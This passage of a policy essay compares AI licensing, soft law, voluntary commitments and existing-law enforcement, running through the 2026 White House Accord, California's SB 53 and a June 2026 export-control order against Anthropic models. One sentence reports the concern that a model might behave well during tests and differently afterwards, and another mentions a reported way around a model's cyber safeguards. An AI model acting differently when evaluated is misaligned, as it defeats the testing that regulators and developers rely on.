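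Altman later turned against licensing, which complicates the argument that licences would simply benefit the leading companies. If they did, OpenAI would have had good reason to keep asking for them.

Tom Wheeler also worries that licensing protects incumbents, but he still wants a new agency. He chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, when it oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalls that broadcasting licences originally carried duties to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them. He also expects unlicensed "pirate AI", like the pirate radio stations his staff used to track down, one of which was a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

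Wheeler would instead set standards for the effects of AI and apply them to every provider. Companies, government and civil society would develop the standards together, much as Thierer proposes, but a new federal agency would approve and enforce them. Wheeler's experience is a useful warning that the duties attached to a licence can weaken over time, but it is a less reliable guide to how licensing affects competition. Two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so a broadcasting licence has to exclude somebody, whereas an AI agency could license every developer that met its safety standard. An industry can also capture an agency that writes its standards but issues no licences.

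### Could the agency do the job?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing tied to a regulator's veto. They examine the conditions that made it possible for drugs and find that several are missing for frontier models.

| | New drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator approves | A molecule that stays the same | A model that developers and users can keep changing |
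| What the tests look for | Mostly known harms, such as liver damage, with established measures | Some harms that nobody has yet seen or imagined |
| Who can see the tests | Regulators, hospitals and outside scientists | Often only the developer |
| Danger before approval | Small, since a failed drug usually stays on the shelf | Theft of the model, or harm during its development |
| Hiding from the regulator | Difficult, partly because insurers pay only for recognised products | Difficult for very large training runs, easier for small or foreign ones |

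Defining the product is difficult. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, notes in *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* that the FDA's authority over drugs depends on a clear event, the marketing of the drug. AI has no such obvious boundary. A law covering every company that develops AI for its own use could include a retailer like Walmart, while a law covering only models on sale would miss a dangerous model that a laboratory kept for itself.

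Testing is harder still. A car safety test can imitate a common kind of crash, but Guha and colleagues call general-purpose models "taskless" because developers do not build them for any one job. Carpenter and Ezell add that a model might learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards. They think the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk is perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI. This is also a problem for voluntary testing, but a worse one for a regulator that has to justify refusing a license.

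A new agency would also need qualified staff. Thierer and Chilson note that the federal government already has 2.1 million civilian workers and more than 430 departments. But few of those workers can evaluate a frontier model, and Guha and colleagues warn of a daunting shortage of AI talent in government. By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners across American government agencies. Guha and colleagues advise against an AI "super-regulator" because it could draw experts away from the agencies that already have them. They would start with independent audits and reports of serious incidents, under a body like the one that oversees the auditors of public companies. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the work it asks for. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed only 26 of them five years later.

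Foreign developers are another difficulty, which Thierer stressed at Brookings. He said that China had 227 of the world's 500 leading supercomputers and that the United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon-180B, an open model larger than Meta's Llama. Hendrycks answered that the supercomputer list mostly reflected ordinary processors, while American companies dominated the specialised chips that matter for AI. He saw those chips as a practical way to control who could train the most powerful models. Thierer (2023) had objected in June, in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, that computing power has countless harmless uses and that policing it worldwide could require mass surveillance. That study is mainly about global regulators, so its warnings apply less to an American agency that inspects a few American companies. In it, Thierer also accepts that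 some uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, may need precautionary rules.

Carpenter and Ezell say that none of these obstacles amounts to "an impossibility result". The FDA began without a veto over most medicines. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until after 1962. Thierer could cite this history to support starting with recalls. But regulatory crises helped bring about the later laws, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI risks might leave no chance to learn from a first disaster.

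Hadfield's proposal at Brookings would let the government learn more before deciding whether to require licences. Developers would register their largest models with a national agency and disclose their training data, size, known abilities and test results. Buying or selling the services of an unregistered model would be illegal. Lieu doubted that officials would learn much, since so few companies could build such models, but Hadfield thought the government knew less than he supposed. Thierer said he was "all right with certain types of registration" and that some safety standards should go beyond best practice, while Hadfield did not want to jump straight to licensing. She and Thierer were closer than their general statements suggested, but they did not agree, because her plan would give the agency the main power of a licensing body by letting it withdraw a developer's registration for supplying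 the wrong customers.

### From a federal agency to the states

By 2025 Thierer had turned much of his attention from a possible federal agency to rules that other governments were already making. In written testimony to a House subcommittee that year, he said American developers risked getting squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state and local mandates. In testimony for another House hearing, he called for a national framework to promote AI and borrowed the line that "paperwork favors the powerful".

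That line is a shorter version of the 2023 argument about rivals' costs, so his reasoning had changed less than the target of his criticism. A national framework also doesn't contradict his opposition to a national regulator, because Congress could override state laws without creating an agency. The three main federal proposals of December 2026 would do roughly the reverse by creating a regulator and leaving stronger state laws in place.

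## Do voluntary commitments and existing law restrain AI developers?

Thierer's approach depends on companies keeping promises that nobody can directly enforce, and on existing law acting as what he calls "an important backstop" when they don't. There is now some evidence on both, part of it from the surveys he cites himself.

### Principles without enforcement

The Arizona State database of 634 programmes is Thierer's best evidence that soft law for AI is already widespread. Its compilers, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that only about 30 percent of the programmes, or roughly 190, publicly mention any means of enforcement or implementation, even counting mild internal measures such as staff training. (The database also goes back to 2001, not 2016 as Thierer says, though about 90 percent of the programmes date from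 2017 to 2019.) Some of the others may have mechanisms that they do not publicise, but outsiders cannot rely on mechanisms they do not know about.

Most of the programmes would also be hard to enforce. According to *Soft law 2.0*, an article from the same project, 79 percent are principles, recommendations or strategies. Only 16 of the 634 are certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes, the type closest to the seal of approval Thierer proposes.

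Marchant still defends soft law. His example in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) is stem cell research, where the top journals publish only scientists who can show they followed agreed standards. Scientists need to publish, so breaking the standards has serious consequences even though they have no legal force. Insurers and courts can put similar pressure on AI companies, for instance if a judge holds a company liable for ignoring principles that the rest of its industry follows. Marchant concedes that companies are harder to pressure when a guideline would cost them money, such as one that required them to give up profitable ways of manipulating people.

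He also thinks private standards for driverless cars have a chance of working because companies want to avoid formal regulation. But if companies follow voluntary standards partly to keep a regulator away, they will have less reason to follow them the more successfully Thierer argues against regulation.

His other figure, that 58 percent of AI startups have a set of principles, is weaker evidence than it looks. For *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) contacted 3,790 startups in early 2021, and 225 (6 percent) responded. Startups that cared about ethics may have been more willing to answer. The researchers statistically adjusted for differences they could observe, such as a company's age, but they could not adjust for how much a startup cared about ethics.

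Adopting principles is also much easier than following them. The survey asked whether companies had ever dismissed an employee, dropped training data or turned down a sale because of their principles. Many of those with principles never had. Some may not have faced a situation that called for such a step, since almost half the companies had fewer than 11 employees. Bessen and colleagues found that startups were more likely to have taken one if they had dealt with the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, and shared data with large technology companies. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that hard law and powerful business partners may help make voluntary principles effective.

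### The White House commitments of 2023

A better test came in July 2023, when seven leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to share information about risks with each other and governments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

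Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and searched for material each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

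The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, are the companies that matter most to the licensing debate. They averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41.

The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, where their average score was 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every type of risk named in the commitments. But all 16 had published something about what their models could do, which also helps them advertise the models.

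A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they may have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Other scores are probably too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 percent, partly because half the companies made no models that generate either and got the points automatically.

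The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Some were already testing their models before July 2023, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4. The study does show that, almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, the public could not tell whether the companies had kept several of their most important promises. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as success and require companies to report on their progress.

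### What existing law has done

Thierer expects regulators and courts to step in when a company breaks a promise or harms someone. They have done so several times since 2025, and the results have varied widely by type of harm.

The FTC's case against DoNotPay went much as Thierer would have predicted. The company had sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. The FTC's final order, issued in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop making such claims without evidence. By then customers had been paying for years, but their losses were small and could be compensated with money.

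Copyright law has cost a frontier developer far more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors had two advantages that most people harmed by an AI system lack. They could identify the copied books, and the Copyright Act lets a court award damages within a set range for each work without proof of what the owner lost.

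Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October, though no payment could repair the harm. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including that the app was a defective product. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, 21 months after Setzer's death. In January 2026 the company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

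This supports Thierer's view that existing law can apply to new technology, since a judge could treat a chatbot app as a product without an AI statute. But the case settled before any court decided whether the app was defective, so other developers still don't know exactly what the law requires of them. The company also made its biggest change only after several families had sued and regulators had begun asking questions.

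Enforcement also depends on who is in office. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and barred it from offering that service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission set the order aside, partly because it thought the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Thierer could fairly reply that a licensing agency would change with each administration too.

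All four cases concerned harms that had already happened or claims already made to customers. None tested whether existing law can deter a company from releasing a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, and there may be no good way to test that in advance.

### The 2026 Accord and California's SB 53

The federal government returned to voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the Accord is not limited to future systems smarter than people. The companies agreed to several layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,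 Safety Promises*.

The Accord at first had no dates, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, both to monitor the safety of its models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January.

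The Accord is still soft law despite its deadlines. Faisal notes that a company that misses one faces no penalty. The White House could embarrass the company or treat it less favourably in other dealings, and the FTC could sue if the company falsely told the public that it had complied. But a company that openly admitted it had not hired an auditor would be hard to accuse of deception. Open Magazine reports that the administration is considering whether to make the framework binding. That possibility gives the companies the kind of incentive that Marchant describes.

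The Accord is still an improvement on the 2023 commitments. It covers fewer companies, and anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date. The quality of the audit is harder to judge, since each company hires its own auditor. The Accord's effectiveness will depend largely on how closely auditors can examine unreleased models and whether the public learns what they find.

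California had taken a different approach exactly a year earlier, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report on it that summarizes its risk assessments. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

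| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | None | An auditor that the company hires | Public reports and the state attorney general |
| Direct penalty for a breach | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Government permission before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |

SB 53 lets each company decide most of what its safety framework says, as soft law does, but makes the company's promises enforceable. This avoids much of the pacing problem, since each developer can update its own framework. The law also covers companies that would never have adopted a code voluntarily. But a company can write an undemanding framework and comply with it perfectly, and the maximum fine is small for a company with billions in revenue.

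Thierer expects states to pass many more AI laws. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), he predicts that the new Congress will not pass a comprehensive federal law and that the growing patchwork of state rules will heavily burden smaller companies that build AI applications. That may be true of the patchwork as a whole, but it is a poor objection to SB 53, because that law's main duties apply to companies with more than half a billion dollars in revenue.

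### The government and Anthropic, June 2026

At the start of June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit unreleased frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before they give trusted partners access. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls it "a textbook example of soft law". Later that month, the federal government used a much blunter form of existing law.

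Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both have the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public that week with extra safeguards against misuse, while only a limited group of customers could use Mythos. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

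The Commerce Department issued the directive under export control law, which lets the government restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law can apply inside the United States because it treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, wherever that person is. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic said that the government had cited "national security authorities" but that its letter gave no details of the concern.

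Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. The company said the method had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other companies' models could also find. The US government had also taken part in testing the safeguards before the launch. This account comes from a company defending its product, and officials may have known things they did not share. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

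Thierer and Chilson, who co-wrote the 2023 essay against licensing, objected within two days. They called the intervention "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem" and warned that arbitrary and unexplained export controls would lead companies to delay new models, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). They compared the threat to a sword of Damocles that might fall on any laboratory without warning. Later that summer, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that other developers were also waiting for officials to agree.

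Anthropic concluded instead that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On this view, officials who are worried about a model will use whatever power is available if Congress hasn't given them a suitable law. June's events fit this view well. The administration ruled out licensing and set up a voluntary review, then within two weeks used a power designed for controlling trade to force a model off the market.

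The episode also complicates Thierer's reliance on existing law. The government acted after release, as he generally prefers, and needed no new agency. But the letter Anthropic received did not explain what was wrong, whereas NHTSA has to identify a defect that the manufacturer can see and contest when it recalls a car.

A licensing statute would not necessarily have prevented this. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls, a licensed developer could still receive the same letter from the Commerce Department. Thierer and Chilson face a similar difficulty, because an administration's promise of restraint would also be soft law. Only Congress or the courts could set firm limits on what officials can do to a model.
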